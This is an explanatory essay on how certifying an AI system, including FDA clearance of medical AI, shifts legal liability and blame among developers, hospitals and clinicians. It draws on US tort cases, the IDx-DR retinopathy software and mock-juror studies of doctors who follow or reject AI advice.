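# How certification of an AI system shifts blame away from the people who rely on it

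## What a certificate says, and what the law can make of it

Certification of an AI system is a finding, by someone other than the people who use it, that the system meets a stated standard. Regulatory approval, clearance, authorisation and a passed audit are all forms of certification. Both public agencies and private bodies certify systems. Hospitals, employers, fleet operators and drivers rely on those systems, often with no means of testing them. When a certified system errs, the people who relied on it can point to the certificate, and courts and legislatures have to decide how much the certificate should count. American law on this question is old and fairly settled for the makers of products, but there is much less of it for users.

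Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. A software company, the developer, built it. A public agency, the certifier, tested it on 2,000 stored scans, found that it flagged 92 of every 100 tumours, and certified it to help radiologists read the scans of adults. That purpose, with the setting and type of user, is the program's intended use. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. Both the hospital and its radiologist are downstream users, meaning anyone other than the developer who relies on the system. The program flags nothing on one patient's scan. The radiologist, with forty more scans to read, glances at the scan for eleven seconds, agrees and signs. A tumour is visible on the scan, but another doctor finds it only eight months later, after it has spread. The patient sues, and the hospital answers that a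 government agency had vouched for the program.

The agency had assessed only one version of the program and its average performance on one set of scans. It had not examined the hospital's scanner, its patients or how many scans the hospital expects a radiologist to read in an hour. The agency had certified a program that misses 8 tumours in 100, so this miss does not show that the agency was wrong. The error rate also weakens the hospital's position, because anyone who read it knew that the program would miss some tumours and that the agency was relying on a radiologist to catch them.

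### Negligence and product liability

The patient can sue for negligence. As Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, such a claim succeeds only if the hospital or radiologist had a duty to take care of the patient, did not meet the standard of care, and injured the patient as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful person or professional would have done in the circumstances. Causation may be the hardest element to prove here, since the patient must show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

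Courts have traditionally judged whether a doctor took reasonable care by what other doctors customarily do. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise US common law and carry weight with judges, moved away from that test in 2024. Its new wording, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *a new standard of care for medical liability* (2025), refers to the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries applying it may sometimes override a custom that has fallen behind, though many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice. Outside medicine, the idea goes back at least to the T.J. Hooper decision of 1932, cited in *Operational Agency* (2026). In that case, about tugboats without working radios, the court warned that a whole trade may be slow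 to adopt new devices. So the hospital cannot be sure of winning by showing that every other hospital trusts the same certificate, although it might be nearly sure in a state that still follows custom.

Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product pays for the injury it causes, even if the seller took all possible care. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a flawed design, or a missing warning. Courts commonly judge a design by weighing its danger against the cost of making it safer. These claims mostly concern the developer, because the hospital uses the program and does not sell it. They are also hard to bring against software. Mello and Guha, who reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injury from software, found courts reluctant to treat software as a product. Plaintiffs also tended to fail when they could show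 that the program was wrong but could not identify the design flaw responsible.

One of those decisions, Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, is close to the invented case. According to the opinion on FindLaw, two family doctors owned a clinic that licensed a heart-screening program from its developer. The software classed a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", the doctors accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. The claim against the doctors went forward on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer on their own. Mello and Guha report that the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence left the final decision to the doctors.

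### Liability, blame and attention

A certificate can shift legal liability (who pays), shift moral blame (who did wrong), and change how closely the user watches the system. Any one of these can change without the others, though people tend to confuse them.

Strict product liability already separates payment from blame, since even a careful manufacturer may owe millions. Contracts can separate them too. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain for indemnity clauses, under which the developer might pay for errors in the program's output and the hospital for errors from misuse. Such a clause changes who pays, not how well anyone behaved. Conversely, if a legislature barred the patient's lawsuit, the radiologist would still have spent only eleven seconds on a scan she was employed to read. How much we blame her depends on facts that a statute can't change, such as whether she could have seen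 the tumour and whether the hospital left her time to look.

Attention can drop even if the law does not change, because people monitor a system less when they expect it to work, a tendency known as automation complacency. A radiologist whom a certificate has made less careful is still as liable as before. If the law then excuses her, she loses one reason to look carefully. She still has others, including her conscience and her professional reputation, so she may still take care without the threat of liability.

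### Five legal effects

A court or legislature can give a certificate any effect from none to a complete bar on suing. Where it has no effect, the certificate is treated as irrelevant and the jury never learns that it exists. Justice Mundy described a Pennsylvania example in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023). A worker fell when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed, and he argued that the design let users knock its locking pins out of place by accident. The manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety rules and an industry standard, but the trial judge excluded that evidence. When jurors asked whether the federal agency inspects every product on the market, he told them to leave the agency out of their deliberations. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence lawyers first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million,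 and the state's supreme court let the verdict stand. Mundy reasoned that compliance is evidence of how careful the manufacturer was, which is not at issue in a strict liability claim.

That reasoning would not keep the hospital's certificate from a jury. The scaffold worker had dropped his negligence claim, but the patient is suing the hospital for negligence, so the jury must decide whether the hospital took reasonable care. *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc* (2016) is a bigger problem for the hospital. In that case the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of evidence that a surgical mesh had regulatory clearance. The agency had asked mainly whether the mesh was equivalent to a device already on the market, and the judges thought the clearance was weak evidence of safety and could easily mislead a jury. On that approach, a certificate's value as evidence depends on the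 examination behind it. If the agency had only compared the hospital's program with an older one, a judge might well exclude the certificate.

More commonly, the certificate is evidence of care, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. This is the ordinary American rule for compliance with safety regulations. Geistfeld (2014) traces it to an 1892 case in which a railway had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing. The US Supreme Court held that neither legislators nor railway commissioners could fix in advance what ordinary care would require in every later case. Under Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a jury may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation in deciding whether the product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a finding of defect. The scaffold manufacturer counted at least 45 states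 that admit such evidence. Its opponent counted fourteen other state high courts that do so, and only in certain circumstances.

Breaking a safety rule affects liability much more than following it does. A product that violates a safety regulation is defective as to the risks the regulation addresses. Likewise, under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. The usual justification is that most safety regulations set minimums, so falling below one is always careless, but a reasonable person might do more than meet it.

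Critics have attacked this rule since the 1980s. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that courts should accept compliance as a defence more often, because regulators have expertise and see a whole field while a jury sees one injured person, and because liability on top of regulation discourages useful products. Geistfeld replies that a court can defer completely to the regulator and still find for the plaintiff, because a regulator who set a minimum never decided that the minimum was enough. This seems right, and it suggests when a certificate should count for more. The comments to section 4 allow a court to treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in dispute and came out of thorough, expert deliberation. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the agency was given false information or the maker withheld information the agency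 needed. In a dispute about how long a radiologist should look at a scan, an average detection rate on stored scans would probably not address the very issue in dispute.

Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, distinguishes three ways a certificate can serve as evidence. It may show that the defendant behaved reasonably, work like an expert's opinion that the product is safe enough, or point to a particular fact on which the agency relied. The hospital could use it in the first way to defend its purchase, and in the third to prove the 92 per cent figure. The second use troubles Wittlin most, since jurors may be unable to tell how good the agency's judgement was, and some states may want jurors to make the final judgement themselves.

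A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because the court assumes that the hospital took due care until the patient proves otherwise. In a negligence case this helps the hospital less than it seems to, since the patient has to prove carelessness anyway. Its effect depends on how much proof the legislature requires to overturn the presumption. The eleven seconds may be enough if ordinary evidence will do, but many claims like this one would fail if the patient needs clear and convincing proof or has to show gross negligence.

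An affirmative defence puts the burden of proof on the hospital but also gives it stronger protection. If the hospital proves the facts listed in the statute, the claim fails even where a jury would have found the radiologist careless. The strength of the defence therefore depends on what the statute lists. If it requires only a valid certificate, the hospital can win by producing the document. If it also requires that the system was used within its intended use, with a radiologist actually reading each scan, the parties will again have to argue about the eleven seconds.

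Immunity means that the patient cannot hold the hospital liable at all for harms of that class, and the case ends before anyone examines what the radiologist did. US law already gives online services this kind of immunity for what their users post. Makers of some medical devices can get much the same protection from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims. Lawmakers can also combine the effects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who pass private certification should be immune from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. It also suggests a variant that limits this immunity to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, and gives developers only a presumption of reasonable care above it. In their law on AI verification, California's lawmakers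 started with immunity but settled on treating certification as evidence.

### Protecting makers and protecting users

The scaffold company, the mesh company and the frontier developers in that proposal are all makers, but the hospital is a buyer. Under the Restatement's treatment of product compliance, a maker relies on having met a standard itself. The hospital bought the program from a company that met one, so the certificate gives it only a reason to trust the program. The legal question is then whether it was reasonable to trust the program in this way, for this patient.

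The certificate is good evidence that the hospital took care in buying the program, at least if someone there read the terms, because a careful hospital would choose a program that an agency had tested. But the agency certified the program as an aid to a radiologist who reads the scan, so the certificate is nearly worthless as evidence that the hospital took care when it let a radiologist clear scans in eleven seconds. A rule that treats "the hospital relied on a certified tool" as one fact will give the hospital either too little credit for buying the program or too much for how it let the radiologist use it.

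Protection for the maker can also leave the user worse off. If immunity or preemption removes the developer from the case, the injured patient still needs compensation and can seek it only from the hospital and the radiologist. In Sampson, the licence contract pushed liability toward the user without a regulator's involvement. Developers have reasons to favour this arrangement. Salesforce told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that customers are responsible for deciding how to use its general-purpose AI tools. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes that comment alongside one from The Future Society, a non-profit, which warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. The Future Society wanted developers, deployers and auditors to share liability. NTIA left open how liability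 should be assigned, including whether an auditor should pay for a faulty audit.

Courts have had few chances to settle these questions for AI. When the American Law Institute began a project on AI and physical harm in 2024, Geistfeld, one of the project's two reporters, said there was too little case law to restate, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute is writing principles instead, and scheduled a June 2026 meeting of its advisers to discuss a draft.

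## Medical device clearance and the doctor who relies on the device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is the certifier in most American disputes about medical AI. If the FDA has reviewed a device thoroughly enough, federal law bars patients from bringing many kinds of injury claim against its maker. Very few AI devices have gone through that review, and this legal protection does not cover the doctor who used the device.

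### Three routes to market

Federal law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III. A new Class III device ordinarily needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker submits detailed evidence about the device, and the FDA reviews that evidence and the label. It approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for the uses on its label. After approval, the maker needs permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness.

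Most makers avoid premarket approval through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one already on the market, called the predicate. Congress set up this route in 1976 so that newcomers could compete with devices already on sale, many of which the FDA had never tested. A 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, against 1,200 for a premarket approval, according to 1987 figures cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

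The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but is not risky enough to need premarket approval. The FDA examines evidence about the device itself and, if satisfied, creates a new category. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that makers of later devices can then use the first device as a predicate for their 510(k) applications.

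Nearly all the AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's public list were cleared under 510(k). The list, which the agency warns is not comprehensive, had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026. IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 clearances under 510(k) (96.2 per cent), 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found the same proportion at the end of 2025, when 1,376 of the 1,430 listed devices had been cleared under 510(k).

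Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the 510(k) route makes no sense for machine learning, because a learned model is a set of statistical relationships and comparing it with an older device (its predicate) reveals little about whether it works. Kim also describes 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, which is a slight overstatement. If the predicate came through De Novo, the maker has to match a device for which the FDA did see evidence, and the agency can set performance standards for Class II devices. But other predicates are much weaker, so a doctor can't tell from the word "cleared" alone how much testing anyone did.

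### Lohr, Riegel and the maker's protection

Both leading cases were against the device manufacturer Medtronic, and both depended on one sentence of the 1976 statute. That sentence forbids states to impose any requirement related to a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement. To get a lawsuit dismissed, a maker therefore has to show that the FDA imposed requirements on the particular device and that the patient's claim would impose different ones.

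Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead under 510(k) in 1982, within about two months of Medtronic's application. The agency told the company by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval", and that suggesting otherwise to customers would be unlawful.

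The U.S. Supreme Court let Lohr's design claims go ahead, adopting the lower court's remark that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the pacemaker lead because it was similar to devices on sale before 1976, but had not required it to take any particular form. The makers of those earlier devices had always had to answer design claims in state courts.

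Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) reached the opposite result. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a coronary artery soon after Riegel had a heart attack. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries as diseased and calcified as his, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel was put on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery.

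This catheter had premarket approval, and eight of the nine justices held that the approval barred the family's claims about its design and label. The FDA requires the maker of an approved device to follow the approved specifications almost exactly, so this catheter had its own federal requirements. A verdict that Medtronic should have designed it differently would have added a state requirement to them. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, thought juries were especially ill-suited to add one, because they see the patient a design hurt but not the patients it helped.

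Justice Ginsburg dissented. Congress had passed the statute after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, was linked to 16 deaths, and more than 500 lawsuits over it were under way. She found no sign that Congress meant to end such suits, and the statute gave injured patients no other source of compensation. She pointed out that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, and that courts had overwhelmingly let patients sue drug makers anyway. She would have let Medtronic show the approval to the jury as evidence of due care.

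Ginsburg seems to be right about the history. Justice Stevens agreed with her about what Congress had wanted, but he voted with the majority because he thought the text of the statute covered more than Congress had foreseen.

A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the FDA's own rules, because a state that awards damages for breaking a federal rule imposes no extra requirement on the maker. Such a claim can be hard to prove. The Riegels brought one over how Medtronic manufactured the catheter and lost it before trial.

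The stronger protection covers about 21 AI products on the FDA's list. Under Lohr, developers of the 1,553 products with 510(k) clearance can generally still be sued over design. Neither decision dealt with De Novo devices, and a court could rule either way on them, because the FDA examines their safety directly, as it did for Riegel's catheter, but usually regulates them afterwards in the same class as wheelchairs.

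### The defendants who remain

Preemption displaces state requirements for devices, but a malpractice claim rests on how the doctor chose the device, used it and interpreted its results. The FDA's finding that a catheter is safe and effective for its labelled uses does not settle whether a doctor chose the right patient for it. In Riegel's operation, the approval would have hurt the doctor's defence because the FDA-reviewed label warned against what the doctor did.

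A patient in Riegel's position today has little chance of winning damages from the maker. The doctor and the hospital may be the only defendants left, although that doesn't make them liable. If the catheter had burst at seven atmospheres, in a suitable artery, because of a poor design, the doctor would have done nothing wrong. The law would bar the design claim, and the patient probably couldn't recover damages from anyone. So when preemption bars claims against the maker, patients bear much of the cost of their injuries.

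Protecting a device's maker from patients' lawsuits also shifts some of the burden to doctors. If the doctor is the only possible defendant, the patient's lawyer has good reason to look hard for the doctor's mistakes. A doctor who was partly at fault can generally make another party contribute to the damages only if that party was also liable to the patient, and a protected maker is not. With a 510(k) device, the patient can sue the maker as well, and the doctor can at least try to pass on part of the damages.

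### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) gave a name to the fear that clinicians will absorb the legal consequences of errors that an AI program helped to cause, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Medical Protection, a non-profit that protects doctors and dentists, has adopted the phrase in a paper calling for law reform. According to Mondaq, it says clinicians risk a negligence claim if they reject appropriate AI advice and risk taking the blame if they follow inappropriate advice.

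Preemption can't be the main reason for this in the United States, because it protects so few AI developers. The difficulty of winning a product liability claim over software matters more, as do licences like the one in Sampson.

Developers can also write the doctor's responsibility into the product's label. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020), a law firm's advice to device companies, recommends making clear in warnings, instructions and marketing that AI is never the "sole arbiter" of a diagnosis. It says a physician should review every AI decision and should not rely on the AI's judgement over their own. The firm says this benefits both patients and companies, since there had been little product litigation over AI in that role. This is sensible advice for a company, because the label protects it even if doctors have no time to review the AI's decisions. The label protects patients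 only if the hospital gives doctors that time.

The "sink" claim is open to dispute. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects early AI cases to resemble older device lawsuits, in which patients mostly sued manufacturers. In Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025), he predicts that doctors will become involved when the device works properly but they depart from the standard of care in using it, as Riegel's doctor would seem to have done.

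The bind that Medical Protection describes is also narrower than it sounds. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight situations set out by legal scholars, which differ in whether the AI was right, whether it recommended standard care and whether the doctor followed it. The scholars expected liability in only two of them, when the doctor rejects correct advice to give standard care and when the doctor follows wrong advice to depart from it. In both, the doctor departs from standard care and the patient is harmed as a result. A doctor who gives the care that a competent colleague would have given without the program should therefore avoid liability in all eight.

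Saenz and colleagues go further and expect courts to favour doctors who follow rigorously validated AI, partly because mock jurors have often excused doctors who followed bad advice from AI. They acknowledge that only decided cases will bring clarity. One co-author, Michael Abràmoff, founded a company that sells this kind of AI.

These arguments do little to excuse the radiologist with the chest scan. The program failed to flag a tumour, and she accepted its result after eleven seconds, missing what a careful radiologist would probably have seen. She is trained to find tumours without the program, so it seems reasonable to expect her to do so, provided the hospital gave her enough time. The "sink" argument is stronger where the doctor has no independent way to check the answer. It may also become stronger as AI becomes ordinary practice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully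 Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use a highly accurate tool. If so, doctors could no longer rely on standard care without the program to protect them from blame.

### What regulators and professional bodies expect

Some software that advises doctors needs no FDA review. A 2016 statute removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a device, and on January 6, 2026, the agency revised its explanation of which programs those are. It issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency replaced that revision with another version on January 29.

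Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from the kind of medical information found in patient records, studies and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program. The chest-scan program fails the first condition, so its developer needs the FDA's permission to sell it.

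The last condition leaves much of the checking to the doctor. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it built and tested the program, which patients the data came from and where performance is poor or unknown. The doctor can then judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. The FDA makes no finding about a program that meets the conditions, because the doctor's own judgement is supposed to be the safeguard. If the program errs, the doctor has no certificate to cite in defence. A patient's lawyer could also ask why the doctor ignored a limitation that the maker had disclosed.

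The agency defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. It says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot use the exemption. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble might avoid review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not.

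This test depends on the task the maker intends the software for. It does not cover a hospital that buys a program meant for unhurried decisions and then gives its doctors a few seconds for each one, which recreates the conditions that worried the FDA. The guidance is non-binding and mainly explains to makers which software the agency will regulate, so the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

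The FDA had reserved the exemption for software that offers options. In the new version, it says it won't enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This may matter for doctors because seeing one answer does less to prompt them to reconsider than seeing a ranked list.

Hospitals have begun to set up their own checks. Saenz and colleagues describe committees that examine a program's training data, run the program silently alongside normal care before anyone relies on it, train staff and watch for drops in performance. These checks are mostly voluntary, but as they spread, a hospital that did none of them would find it harder to argue that it had acted as a careful hospital would.

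The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, distinguishes AI systems by how independently they work. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening* reports that the AMA recommends that developers accept legal liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance when their systems are autonomous, meaning they reach a diagnosis without a clinician. The AMA represents doctors, and courts do not have to follow its recommendation, but at least one developer had already adopted the same position.

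### The developer that accepted liability

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and many patients wait a long time to see an eye specialist. Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, designed IDx-DR to test for the condition in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs each eye, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that they should be retested later. No specialist checks the images. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, states in its brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms".

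The FDA granted IDx-DR's De Novo request in April 2018. The permission is narrow, according to the agency's decision summary, published by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The system is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it works with only one model of camera. It does not detect glaucoma or any other eye disease.

The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The people who operated it had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the software's results. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them (87.4 per cent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5 per cent). The targets were 85 per cent for detection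 and 82.5 per cent for correct clearance.

By these figures, the software gave false negative results for 25 patients, about one in eight of those with the disease. It detected the disease in every patient above a certain point on the standard severity scale, but missed 3 of the 19 in whom a different type of scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

In Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff explains why he accepts liability. He says that doctors are rightly liable for their own medical decisions, but that a primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR has in effect outsourced this one, so the developer should be liable for it. There was also a commercial reason. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) write in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* that settling the question of liability helps persuade physicians to accept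 the system. Two of the three held shares in the company.

Most primary care doctors cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to overrule the software, so they would be reluctant to buy a system that left them responsible for its errors. A developer selling to radiologists can instead describe its program as an aid and leave the diagnosis to them, because they have the expertise to make it.

The trial's design probably made the promise affordable. The company had tested the whole procedure as clinics would use it, with novice operators and no expert to correct bad results, so it could reasonably estimate how often the system would be wrong. A developer whose program assists radiologists can't estimate this from the program's accuracy alone, because the final error rate depends on how carefully each radiologist looks. The company also had income to offset the risk, since US public insurance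 came to pay about $55 per test. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* notes that the system also carried malpractice and liability insurance.

The company's acceptance of liability is a private commitment that the FDA did not require. A patient can still sue the clinic. In practice, the commitment works like the indemnity clauses that hospitals negotiate, so its value depends on the contract and on whether the company or its insurer can pay. Saenz and colleagues note that AI developers may try to cap their total liability or have the hospital cover harm that its staff cause.

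Clearance also covers only the algorithm's performance. In its summary, the FDA tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. A clinic that received a positive result and never told the patient would have made its own mistake. A clinic that used a different camera or tested someone already diagnosed with retinopathy would very likely have made one too, because the trial did not measure how often the software errs in those cases.

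## How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In an American malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor took reasonable care. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, the legal scholars who set out the eight situations above, expected the answer to depend on whether the doctor gave standard care, whatever the AI program advised. Real verdicts about medical AI are scarce, so researchers have since tested this by asking ordinary people to judge invented cases. Participants tended to blame a doctor less for a harmful treatment if a program had recommended it, and to blame a radiologist more for missing something that a program had caught. None of these experiments compared an approved program with an unapproved one, so they measure the effect of the advice, not of certification.

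### One chemotherapy dose, judged twice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) borrowed their case from Price and his co-authors. A woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses a program called Oncology-AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The program recommends either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions of the case and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A low rating suggests the participant would be more willing to hold the doctor liable. The researchers ran the study in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 US adults.

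Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany. They surveyed the public in the US and Germany in 2023, and German doctors in 2023 and 2024. After excluding people who failed attention checks or did not finish, they had 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the defendant was careless. Members of the public imagined themselves as jurors, and the doctors imagined themselves as the expert. All participants were told that the treatment had caused the patient's decline, so they had to judge only whether the doctor had been careless.

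| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Accepts advice to give standard dose | Rejects advice to give standard dose | Accepts advice to give nonstandard dose | Rejects advice to give nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
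| German doctors (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' highest average as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Both teams compared the ratings with four patterns. If people think doctors should follow the AI, they will rate the two doctors who accept its advice high and the two who reject it low. If they think doctors should stick to standard care, only the dose will affect the ratings. If they leave such decisions to doctors, all four ratings will be about the same. In the fourth pattern, called "follow both", people give separate credit for following the AI and for giving the standard dose, so a doctor who does both gets the highest rating, a doctor who does neither gets the lowest, and the other two fall in between.

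The American ratings fit "follow both" closely. In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The same averages could have come from two groups of participants, one caring only about the AI's advice and the other only about standard care. Tobia and colleagues checked for this, but the ratings for each story clustered around one peak instead of two, and 77 per cent of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

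Price and his co-authors were therefore only partly right about jurors. Providing standard care did help the doctor, but a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose scored higher than one who rejected that advice (5.09 against 4.55).

The 2023 American sample ranked the four stories in the same order, but the differences were much smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, or from 1.14 standard deviations to about 0.44. The AI's support now added 0.42 points, about a third of what it added in 2020. Most of the change came from greater tolerance of doctors who rejected standard advice. Those doctors still averaged 4.74, above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards accepting that a careful doctor might have done the same.

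Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, which is fair for the pattern of results, but a doctor worried about being sued would care more about the size of the effect. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think most doctors do. The later American results suggest that the incentive shrank instead, though some of the drop may be because the teams recruited through different survey companies.

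German adults gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's support. German doctors were the most lenient group, and they rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice about equally for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues classify the German doctors as "follow both" too, but this is doubtful because only the choice to accept or reject the advice had a statistically clear effect in that group, which is what "follow AI" predicts. The sample of 248 doctors, fewer than the researchers had wanted, may be too small to tell the two patterns apart.

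The finding that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice alike also needs some caution, because the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage for accepting it. They had decided beforehand to treat the two as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation. Among US adults that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point gap they report as a real effect for standard advice.

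### What participants knew about approval

Tobia and colleagues told every participant that Oncology-AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Approval therefore can't explain any difference between their four stories, and the results don't show how people would have judged a doctor who followed an unapproved program. Approval might account for much of the credit doctors received for following the AI, but participants might also have trusted any program that a hospital used every day.

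Tacconelli and colleagues presented the program as a routine tool that the hospital had adopted, but they do not report whether they mentioned approval. In *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, an early summary of the project, Tacconelli (2023) wrote that the American survey used the "same experimental manipulations" as the original. The survey therefore probably kept the statement about approval, but the phrase may not cover it, because the manipulations were the AI's advice and the doctor's decision. If the team left the statement out, that might be another reason the effect shrank.

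A researcher could measure the effect of approval by telling some participants that a regulator had approved the program and others that no regulator had reviewed it. Approval might protect a doctor who accepted bad advice, and it might also count against a doctor who rejected good advice. A legislature considering a legal defence for users of certified AI would need to know about both effects. If approval already makes jurors harsher on doctors who disagree with a program, doctors have a reason to follow its advice even before the law changes.

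### Radiologists who miss what the AI finds

Every doctor in the chemotherapy stories had AI advice, so the gap in judgments between doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it could reflect credit for accepting, blame for rejecting, or both. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues included a doctor without AI in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants read that the radiologist worked without AI. Others read that an AI program had caught the abnormality or had missed it too, and some of them also learned how often the program made mistakes.

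In the brain case, agreeing with the program gave the radiologist little or no protection. When there was no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the program had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Wrongly disagreeing with the program greatly weakened the radiologist's defence, with nearly three-quarters siding with the patient when the program had caught the bleed.

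Much of the gap in the chemotherapy studies may also be a penalty for rejecting advice, although choosing a dose is a different task from spotting a bleed. Hindsight probably contributes to the results of both kinds of study. Every chemotherapy story ended in harm, so when a doctor had rejected the AI's advice, that advice looked right in hindsight. Real jurors also usually know that the outcome was bad, because patients rarely sue over a decision that turned out well.

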